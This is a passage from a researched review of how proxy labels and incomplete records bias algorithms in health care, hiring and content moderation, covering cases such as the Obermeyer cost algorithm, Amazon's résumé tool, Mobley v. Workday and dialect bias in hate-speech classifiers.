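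The researchers also contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

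This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, because only the label changed. It also shows that relabeling can be a practical fix, at least when a company already has data on the better measure.

### Choosing what to predict

The hospital's records already contained data on illness, including diagnoses and laboratory results. But the decision to treat illness, rather than spending, as the quantity of interest could not come from those records. That decision is a form of specification, because it depends on what the program is for.

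The algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, and total cost was a poor target for that. Obermeyer and colleagues still call it a reasonable choice, since the programs also aim to save money. But the programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on services such as primary care. So even a hospital that cared only about savings might do better to predict avoidable costs.

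Illness is also only a proxy for how much each patient would benefit from the program, which is what a hospital would ideally predict. Estimating that benefit would require comparing what would happen to the same patient with and without the extra care. Hospitals instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The researchers acknowledge this assumption and note that no single number measures health precisely. Their comparison of Black and White patients did not examine how race interacts with other characteristics. They also warn that other developers may not be as cooperative.

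Recorded illness can have the same defect as spending, since a patient usually has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If doctors had recorded only three of patient B's five conditions, B would rank last by illness too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) notes that diagnoses can also reflect doctors' judgment and limited resources. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, recommend checking how a label was made. For a model of diabetes risk, they combined people's reports of a diagnosis with the results of a blood test those people took in a national survey. With the reports alone, the model might have underestimated risk in groups with less access to care.

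Obermeyer and colleagues' blood-pressure and blood-sugar results make it unlikely that differences in diagnosis alone explain the disparity they found. If illness went unrecorded more often among Black patients, the count of recorded conditions understates the disparity, and a model trained on that count would correct only part of it.

### Predicting cost without past spending

When only cost data are available, another fix is to change the model's inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict future costs, using synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate their confidential records. One model used all the available information, including past spending and demographics, while the other used only current health. For every program size tested, the health-only model selected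 more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and also more Black patients.

More information usually improves predictions of the label, but it can make predictions of the true quantity worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this happens when the added information helps predict the label but is unrelated to the true quantity among people who are otherwise alike. In the three-patient example, a model that uses only the number of conditions gives A and B the same prediction, their average cost of $11,500. Because this is more than C's $11,000, A and B get the places, even though the model still predicts cost and its predictions for A and B are now wrong.

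Someone still has to judge which information reflects need and which reflects access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude that developers need a theory of how the records came about, because the true quantity is often missing from the data.

Milliman, a company that sells such models, reported a result that seems to conflict with the original study. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) tested two of the company's cost-prediction models on 135,247 Black Medicare patients and an equal number of White Medicare patients of similar ages. Among patients with the top 3% of scores from one model, Black patients had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients 21.7. The other model also showed almost no difference. Rode and Leida suggest this may be because the models don't use past costs and make only limited use of past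 procedures.

That explanation fits Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result, but Rode and Leida did not add past costs to the models to test it. Their data also suggest another explanation. In the age-matched sample, Black and White patients had almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 and 9.3), but the Black patients cost about 7% more. So the spending gap that skewed the original algorithm may not have existed in this population, at least on average. The test shows that predicting cost doesn't always produce this disparity, but it is weak evidence about populations where Black patients receive less care for the same illnesses. Rode and Leida also lacked clinical measurements and acknowledge that their analysis can't account for undiagnosed illnesses.

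### The response since 2019

The original paper did not name the algorithm, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted. New York regulators identified it as Impact Pro, a UnitedHealth Group product. In October 2019 they told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true, but it did not answer the criticism that hospitals used predicted cost to measure need.

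The company also said that the score was only one of many pieces of information, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Doctors made many of the enrollment decisions, but at the hospital in the study they corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%.

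In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they were working unpaid with the manufacturer to build better health measures into a future version. They also offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from health algorithms, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. Later guidance calls for checking the choice of label. For example, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a check of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. But in 2025, Coots and colleagues still described selecting patients by predicted cost as "a common strategy."

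Researchers have also developed statistical tests for poor labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of Obermeyer and colleagues' three labels from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. With this method, a hospital might not need to collect a full dataset for every possible label, but people would still have to propose the labels to compare.

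In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes a test of whether a model predicts something it shouldn't. The user names one or more acceptable outcomes and one impermissible one. The test adjusts the model's scores to each outcome and compares the prediction errors. A model passes only if there is strong statistical evidence that it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the impermissible one. A hospital could name high spending as the impermissible outcome and serious illness as the acceptable one, but only if it already suspected that spending was the wrong target and had data on illness. Coston notes that standard evaluations can miss the same problem when developers use past hiring decisions as a proxy for job performance.

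## Hiring: what past selection records can and cannot show

An employer may want to predict how well applicants would do a job, but it usually has better records of whom its recruiters chose. Like health spending, those choices are a proxy. The records also have a large gap, because the employer never sees how the people it turned away would have performed. A system that follows these records closely favors the kinds of people the employer has hired before, even if its recruiters chose unfairly or passed over better applicants.

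### How common unequal treatment is

Ordinary hiring records can't show whether recruiters discriminate. Suppose an employer contacts 24% of its white applicants and 22% of its Black applicants. The recruiters may have treated equally qualified applicants differently, or the two groups may have had different qualifications that the records don't show. Economists avoid this problem with correspondence experiments, in which they send employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names, so that apart from the names, the groups differ only by chance.

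The largest such study in the United States is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022). The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's largest employers and recorded whether the employer got in touch. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points compared with a distinctively white one. In *Resume Experiment Reveals Racial Bias Still Plagues Applicants To Major U.S. Companies*, Catacora (2024) relays a press report that employers contacted the presumed white applicants 9.5% more often. These figures suggest contact rates of roughly 24% for white names and 22% for Black names.

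The racial gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A company one standard deviation above the average had a gap of 4.0 points, and one equally far below it had a gap of 0.2. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%. The average gap between men and women was not significant, but only because some companies favored men and others favored women. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* reports that applicants who listed an LGBTQ+ club or gender-neutral pronouns had about the same contact rates as others.

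The experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured whether employers contacted applicants, not whether they hired them. A name can also suggest social class, not only race. But the names were assigned at random, so differences in qualifications can't explain the gap in contact rates.

The concentration matters as much as the average for anyone who trains a model on hiring records. Records from many of these companies would contain little racial bias. But if a software vendor trained one model on all 108 companies' records, it might reduce the gap at the worst companies while introducing one at companies that had none.

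### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known hiring model of this kind never went into full use. According to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), an Amazon team began building programs in 2014 that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. By 2015, Amazon realized that the tool wasn't rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a club, and graduates of two women's colleges.

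Engineers edited the programs to treat those words as neutral. But according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company couldn't be sure that the tool would not discriminate in other ways, and it had abandoned the project by early 2017. The tool also recommended unqualified people, and its results looked almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone.

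The public account of this case doesn't establish that the model copied sexist recruiters, though people often cite it as proof. Goodman's *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* gives a simpler explanation. A tool that looks for résumés resembling those in its training data will reproduce the makeup of the existing workforce.

Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women apply over ten years, and recruiters hire 10% of each. The word "women's" appears on 200 of the women's résumés, and 20 of those 200 women are hired. A model trained to distinguish successful applicants from unsuccessful ones would have no basis for penalizing the word, because applicants who used it were hired at the same rate as everyone else. A model that scores résumés by their resemblance to those of past hires would treat the word as unusual, because only 2% of hires used it. Scoring by resemblance can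 therefore disadvantage women even if the recruiters treated everyone equally. Amazon never published the tool's design, and either mechanism, or both, could have produced what Dastin reports.

### Learning the recruiters' preferences

When recruiters have discriminated, a model that accurately predicts their choices also predicts their discrimination, and using it can make the discrimination worse. Suppose 100 equally qualified applicants, 50 with white-sounding names and 50 with Black-sounding names, compete for 20 interviews. Recruiters with the average bias that Kline and colleagues measured would interview ten or eleven applicants with white-sounding names and nine or ten with Black-sounding names. A model trained on those recruiters' decisions predicts a 24% chance of contact for applicants with white-sounding names and 22% for those with Black-sounding names. If the employer interviews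 the 20 applicants with the highest predictions, all 20 will have white-sounding names.

Real applicants differ in many ways besides their names, so the effect would rarely be this extreme. But the example shows that ranking applies a small, consistent preference in every near tie, whereas the recruiters applied it loosely.

Deleting names from the data helps only if nothing else in a résumé is correlated with race or sex. In Amazon's case, the colleges that applicants listed were correlated with sex.

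### The applicants nobody hired

Job performance would be a better target, but the employer can observe it only for the people it hired. Suppose 800 applicants had a conventional background. The employer hired 240 of them, of whom 180 did well. Another 200 had an unusual background, such as a long career break. The employer hired 10 of them, of whom 8 did well.

Among the people hired, 80% of those with unusual backgrounds succeeded, compared with 75% of those with conventional ones. The records show almost nothing about the applicants as a whole. The share of suitable applicants in the unusual group could be anywhere from 4%, if all 190 who were rejected would have failed, to 99%, if all of them would have succeeded. For the conventional group, the range is 22.5% to 92.5%. Either group could therefore be much better than the other, and more years of records under the same hiring policy would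 not narrow the ranges.

To narrow them, an analyst has to assume something about the people the employer rejected. Analysts usually assume that these people resemble those it hired with similar résumés. This may be wrong, because recruiters try to hire the better applicants and may notice things in interviews that the log doesn't record. If they demanded more from applicants with career breaks, the ten they hired would be an especially strong group. The performance ratings may also reflect the biases of the managers who gave them.

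In the sepsis records, nearly every patient received some treatment, and the records show who survived. An employer's records have no outcome for most applicants, because they were not hired. The only ways to learn how such applicants would perform are to find people who were hired despite the usual rule or to hire some whom the rule would exclude.

### Giving rare applicants a bonus

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) treats the second option as a design problem. It models hiring as a bandit problem, like choosing between slot machines with few recorded plays. A company has to balance choosing from groups with a proven record (exploitation) against choosing from less familiar groups to find out how good they are (exploration), but standard hiring algorithms only exploit.

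Their alternative adds an exploration bonus to each applicant's estimated chance of success. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, the bonus is largest for the candidates the company knows least about, who might be rare because of their education, work history or demographics.

In its simplest form, this rule adds β/√n to the company's estimate instead of subtracting it as the pessimism rule does. Here n is the number of similar applicants the company has already interviewed. The table compares the pessimistic and exploratory scores for two kinds of applicant, using invented numbers and β = 0.5.

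| | Conventional background | Rare background |
|---|---|---|
| Past interviews | 400 | 4 |
| Share of interviews that led to a hire | 30% | 25% |
| Pessimistic score | 0.275 | 0 |
| Exploratory score | 0.325 | 0.50 |

A pessimistic system never interviews the rare applicants, so their count stays at four and the penalty never shrinks. The exploratory system interviews them and collects data on how they do. If 20 of 100 interviews lead to a hire, their score falls to 0.25, and the system goes back to conventional applicants. If 40 do, their score is 0.45, and the company has found good people it used to overlook.

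Li, Raymond and Bergman tested their algorithm, which includes an exploration bonus, on nearly 90,000 past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They compared it with a standard algorithm trained only to predict who would be hired after an interview. Both algorithms chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the company's screeners had chosen. Black and Hispanic applicants made up about a tenth of the people the screeners selected, nearly a quarter of those selected with the exploration bonus, and around 5% or less of those selected by the standard algorithm.

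The researchers faced the missing-outcomes problem themselves, because they couldn't know how an applicant would have done in an interview that never took place. One of their checks relied on the fact that some screeners approved many more applicants than others. Applicants were matched with screeners largely by chance, so some got an interview only because their screener was lenient. The researchers could use these applicants' results to estimate how similar applicants with stricter screeners would have done. Among these borderline applicants, those with high scores from the exploratory algorithm did better.

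This is good evidence that unfamiliar applicants can be worth interviewing and that a system trained only on past data can miss them. It is weaker evidence about who would do the job well, because the algorithm was trained on whether the company hired each person and so learned the preferences of its interviewers and hiring managers. An exploration bonus widens the range of applicants the algorithm learns about, but it doesn't make being hired a better measure of job performance. The comparison also came from old records rather than from a trial in which the algorithm chose real interviewees. A bonus that depends directly on an applicant's race or sex would be legally risky in the United States, where the main employment discrimination law prohibits treating individuals differently on those grounds.

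Exploration suits interviews because a wasted interview takes only an hour or two. A system should not get an exploration bonus for trying a tenfold overdose, which could seriously harm a patient. In medicine and robotics, the harm a bad experiment can do is the main argument for pessimism. In hiring, much of the harm from caution falls on the applicants the system avoids, and an employer that never meets them has no way of noticing. Some OOD defenses send unfamiliar cases to a person instead of rejecting them, but this helps the applicant only if that person has an open mind.

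### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American law offers a standard that does not depend on how familiar a selection is. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the law also prohibits some practices that are neutral in form but exclude one group much more than another. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and they call intentional discrimination disparate treatment.

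Four federal agencies set out a simple test for adverse impact in their Uniform Guidelines of 1978. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer hires 60 of 200 men and 20 of 100 women. The rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio is 20/30, or about 0.67, so the employer fails the test. It would have needed to hire at least 24 women to pass.

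A low ratio doesn't decide the case. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), summarizes the three steps of a claim at trial. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

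An employer that defends a résumé model by proving that it predicts the company's past hiring decisions with 95% accuracy has shown only that the model is consistent with past practice. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer that relies on a statistical correlation has to show that its selection method correlates with performance on important parts of the job. Custom can count as evidence in negligence cases, but in *Griggs* the Court said that even a neutral employment practice is unlawful if it operates to "freeze" the effects of earlier discrimination. A model trained to imitate hiring decisions from a discriminatory period could have that effect.

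The evidence in *Griggs* also showed how some of the people excluded by a job requirement would have performed, which hiring records usually do not show. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. But it had employed people in those jobs before it introduced the requirements, and those without diplomas or test scores had continued to do well.

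### Objections to outcome ratios

The four-fifths ratio is a crude measure on its own. If an employer hires three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, which is below the threshold, but hiring one more woman would make the rates equal. With 10,000 applicants in each group and hiring rates of 30% and 25%, the ratio is 0.83, so the employer passes even though chance would almost never produce such a gap. The result can also depend on whether one counts passes or failures. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, yet the second group fails the check five times as often. The Guidelines partly allow for these problems by letting agencies also consider statistical significance and practical importance.

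More seriously, the ratio can miss proven discrimination. In the correspondence experiment, employers contacted white applicants 9.5% more often than Black applicants, so the ratio of contact rates was about 0.91. The average employer would pass the test, which requires only 0.8, even though the randomly assigned names show that employers treated equal applicants differently. The ratio can also fall below 0.8 without any discrimination, for example when fewer members of one group have a license that the job requires. The business-necessity defense covers such cases.

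The Office of Legal Counsel raises a constitutional objection. It argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will quietly choose people by race to keep their ratios up. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven's fire department threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The office also considers the required proof of validity far too demanding, and counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for just one kind of study. In its view, disparate impact is lawful only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Under this approach, employers would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless proved otherwise.

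The concern about quotas is reasonable, since hiring by race is the easiest way to fix a bad ratio, but the law already limits that response. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven in *Ricci* because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the exam. Title VII also does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. An employer with a low ratio can look for a better selection method instead, much as changing the label in the health-care algorithm reduced the racial disparity without selecting anyone by race.

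A test based on intent also has a drawback. A model can learn that graduates of women's colleges are unusual without anyone intending it, and an employer that buys the model may not know this has happened. If a practice is unlawful only when it suggests bad intent, much of this harm would be lawful. Hiring data cannot settle whether it should be, because that is a dispute about the legal standard itself.

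### The law in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely adopted the intent-based view. In April 2025, President Trump told them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote its opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The EEOC has since moved to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

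The opinion did not change the statute. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and that people can still bring private claims and claims under state law. Most enforcement would not have come from the EEOC anyway. It receives more than 88,000 complaints a year but filed only about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in its 2026 fiscal year, according to the law firm Littler (2026).

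A change in data collection may last longer. In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports that large companies have had to file since 1966 on the race and sex of their employees (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to diversify. The reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they never gave selection rates directly, but the agency has used them to decide where to investigate.

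The most important private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its software, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she refused to dismiss the claims in June 2026. The plaintiffs have also asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants.

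Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's November 10 reply. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer configures the features differently, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages. If so, nobody can yet calculate an age ratio from those data, whether or not the software discriminates.

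Workday adds that plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds because most applications end in rejection or silence, so the reports would look much alike even if the features had considerably lowered older applicants' chances. A useful comparison would need selection rates by age at both sets of employers. Judge Lin will hear the motions on March 9, 2027. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion has little bearing on the age claim because it explicitly leaves age discrimination aside.

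Some states and cities have moved the opposite way from the federal government. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the selection ratios by race and sex. It sets no minimum ratio and doesn't cover age. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day, but a December 2025 state comptroller's audit found that the city was doing little to enforce the law.

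### Audits of language models

Employers increasingly screen résumés with general-purpose language models, which are trained on text from across the internet rather than one company's hiring records. Researchers can audit these models the way economists audit employers, by changing the name on a résumé and keeping the rest the same. This is much cheaper than sending applications to real companies, and it doesn't require outcome data for rejected applicants.

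*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomized names and qualifications. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores than comparable white men. The researchers estimated that these differences would change otherwise similar applicants' chances of being hired by about one to three percentage points. That is close in size to the average racial gap in the correspondence experiment, although the pattern by sex differs.

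Such results depend heavily on the setting. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks started with simple tests in which telling the model not to discriminate seemed to remove the bias. They then added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, this time in favor of Black and female candidates, even when the model was told not to discriminate.

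Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. The change in direction matters more, because an employer can't infer from a vendor's test, or from the history of discrimination in hiring, which applicants a model will disadvantage in the employer's own setup. Karvonen and Marks had more success when they found the directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and sex and neutralized them. This kept the gaps below 2.5% in every setting they tried, but it requires access to a model's internals, which employers that rent a model from its developer usually don't have.

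## Content moderation: tolerated abuse and penalized dialects

Unlike an employer's records, which contain a decision about every applicant, a social media platform's records lack decisions about some posts because moderators can't review everything. If a comment is still online, a moderator may have approved it or never seen it, and the log usually looks the same either way. People who label posts for abuse datasets also mark many harmless posts as abusive, especially posts in African American English. A system trained on these records and labels can therefore learn both to tolerate common abuse and to penalize a dialect.

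### Measuring what moderators leave up

Reddit consists of thousands of communities, each moderated by volunteers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) examined 97 of the most popular ones for violations of eight norms that moderators enforce in nearly all of them. The norms forbid personal attacks, bigotry, misogynistic or vulgar slurs, inflammatory political claims, links to pornography, abuse of moderators, attacks on Reddit itself, and telling people they are too sensitive. Some violations are mild enough that most people would not call them abuse.

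The researchers trained a classifier for each of 97 communities to predict whether its moderators would remove a comment. They ran all the classifiers on random samples of comments that were still online and flagged a comment if at least 80 classifiers predicted removal. Crowd workers who had passed a test then checked a sample of the flagged comments. Three workers judged each comment directly, and the majority decided whether it broke a norm. These labels are normative because they record whether a comment broke a rule, not just whether it contained a particular word. The researchers also read unflagged comments and found that about 1% broke a norm.

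For example, the classifiers flagged about 25% of the comments in the r/videos community, and about a fifth of those were violations. Adding 1% of the other 75% gives an estimate of 5% + 0.75%, or 5.75%. The researchers repeated this calculation 1,000 times with resampled data for all the communities to measure the uncertainty in the overall estimate.

An estimated 6.25% of the comments that moderators left up in 2016–17 were violations (95% confidence interval 5.4% to 7.1%). For December 2020, the estimate was 4.28% (2.5% to 6.3%). The paper's abstract calls these percentages of all comments, but the results section makes clear that they exclude comments moderators removed. Moderators removed 4.86% of all violations in the first period and 10.54% in the second. The table combines these figures for every 10,000 comments left up.

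| | 2016–17 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations still online | 625 | 428 |
| Violations removed | about 32 | about 50 |

### Reading "not removed" as "acceptable"

If a developer trains a classifier on the 2016–17 comments and treats every comment that stayed up as acceptable, the training data will contain 625 violations labeled acceptable for every 32 labeled unacceptable. An accurate model will learn that a violation has about a 5% chance of removal, so it will predict "acceptable" for a typical violation.

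The same is true of each of the eight norms separately. Moderators removed links to pornography at the highest rate, but still only 35% of them in 2016–17 and 45% in 2020. In 2016–17, they removed 26% of comments that abused moderators, about six times the rate for inflammatory political claims (4.3%) and for misogynistic or vulgar comments (4.1%, the lowest of the eight).

An OOD defense would turn this pattern into a rule. Under the 5% threshold from the example of treatments A to D, a moderation system could never remove a misogynistic slur or an inflammatory political claim, because removal is too rare in the data.

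The removals are still useful evidence. The researchers' data include about 2.8 million removed comments and 253 million left up, or roughly 112 removed for every 10,000 left up. Only about 32 of those 112 broke one of the eight norms, and many of the others presumably broke a community's own rules. A comment that broke none of the norms had a less than 1% chance of being removed, and a violation was about six times as likely to be removed. A model can use this difference to rank comments for review, much as Park and colleagues used their classifiers. But about four in five of the comments the classifiers flagged were not violations, so the workers' judgments were essential.

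### Why violations stay up

Some communities choose to allow what most others forbid, such as sexual content or heated political claims, so non-removal is not always a mistake. In r/politics, 14.5% of the comments left up broke one of the eight norms, compared with 0.9% in r/AskHistorians. But this tolerance explains only a small part of the total. The rate was still 5.3% without the 17 communities devoted to politics or sexual content.

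Lack of time is probably a bigger reason. Reddit's moderators are unpaid and often overworked, and communities with more moderators per comment had fewer violations. Moderators also tend to review comments only after somebody reports them. Park and colleagues suggest that pornographic links come down more often partly because simple software can recognize the web addresses, and perhaps because Reddit pressures communities that leave such links up.

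The workers also saw each comment without the conversation around it, so they may have missed insults that only make sense in context and mistaken teasing between friends for personal attacks.

A platform could distinguish between some of these explanations by recording which comments a moderator reviewed and decided to keep. Those decisions would be evidence about what the community accepts, while a comment that nobody reviewed provides almost none.

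### Harmless speech marked as abuse

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. In 2019, two research teams showed that classifiers for abusive language flagged AAE as abusive much more often than other English.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five collections of tweets that people had labeled for abuse. They then ran the classifiers on other tweets, from users whose language resembled that of either mostly Black or mostly white neighborhoods. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers were significantly more likely to give a negative label, such as "hate speech" or "harassment", to tweets from users whose language resembled that of mostly Black neighborhoods. The gap was largest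 when the classifier was trained on a dataset that Davidson had helped build two years earlier. That classifier marked 17.3% of these users' tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the other users' tweets.

Part of the gap came from vocabulary. Users in the first group were fifteen times as likely to use a reclaimed form of a racial slur, which Black speakers often use in a friendly or neutral way. When the researchers compared only tweets containing that word, most of the gaps narrowed and a few reversed. But the classifier with the largest gap now marked more than 99% of both groups' tweets as hateful or offensive, because it had learned to flag the word regardless of who used it or how.

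Nobody had checked which of these tweets were abusive, so Davidson and colleagues couldn't rule out that the two groups differed in how often they posted abuse. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, reduced this problem by looking at tweets that the annotators had considered harmless. A classifier trained on the same 2017 dataset marked 46.3% of those tweets in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% in white-aligned English.

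A standard accuracy test would have hidden this gap, because the classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found the likely reason. Annotators had labeled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test data as toxic, so a classifier that called every AAE tweet toxic would have been about 97% accurate on them. The 46.3% figure is imprecise because it is based on only the 49 remaining AAE tweets, which were labeled harmless. But Sap and colleagues found a similar gap in a larger dataset, where a classifier wrongly marked 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

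In the 2017 data, annotators called an AAE tweet harmless only about 3% of the time. A 5% threshold would rule out that label, so the system would have to treat every AAE tweet as abusive. On Reddit, the same threshold would have protected misogynistic slurs from removal.

Xia and colleagues tried to fix the problem during training by penalizing the classifier if its internal representation of a tweet revealed the dialect. The share of AAE tweets wrongly marked as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7% on the larger dataset but rose from 38.3% to 42.6% on the 2017 dataset. The rise may be due to chance, since there were so few harmless tweets to test on. But a training method can do little if the data contain almost no examples of harmless AAE.

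### How the labels went wrong

The bias began with how researchers collected the tweets. Abuse is rare, so they searched Twitter for words on lists of hateful terms. Some of those words are common in AAE, so the datasets contained a lot of AAE, much of it with words that annotators were likely to find offensive.

The annotators also usually didn't know who wrote a tweet or to whom, because they saw only its text. Sap and colleagues tested how much this mattered by asking crowd workers about 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text. Another also learned which dialect the tweet was probably in, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

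| Information given | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The experiment shows that the labels depended on information missing from the tweet, but not that the lower figures are correct. Three quarters of the workers who reported their race were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

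Annotators' beliefs matter too, though more for tolerated abuse than for penalized dialects. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people rated 15 posts and filled in questionnaires about their views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, and AAE posts as more racist, with a correlation of only 0.09. Squaring these correlations shows that racist beliefs are associated with about a third of the variation between annotators in ratings of anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for AAE posts. In a second study, with 571 posts, conservative annotators also rated AAE posts as more offensive.

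Choosing better annotators is only a partial solution. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in their ratings of posts in African American English (AAE). Davidson and colleagues found that a classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racism activists marked tweets in the Black-aligned group as sexist almost twice as often as those in the white-aligned group.

### What newer systems get wrong

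Those classifiers are now out of date, and Perspective, a widely used moderation tool of that period, is being retired. Newer systems interpret language far better, but they still make both kinds of error.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five services missed too much implicit hate, which insults a group without using slurs. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too many posts arguing against hate.

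*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) found the same pattern in five open systems tested in eleven languages. In English, PolyGuard, a 2025 model, missed less than 1% of implicit hate but flagged 61% of harmless posts that resembled hate. A larger model in the Qwen3Guard family flagged only 26% of the harmless posts and missed 9% of the hate, but in Hindi written in Latin letters it missed 77% of the hate. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the systems were reliably worse than native speakers at telling hate from harmless look-alikes. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard were designed to screen chatbot requests, not social media posts. The authors are affiliated with a company that sells moderation software, but the test cases and labels came from public collections that other researchers built.

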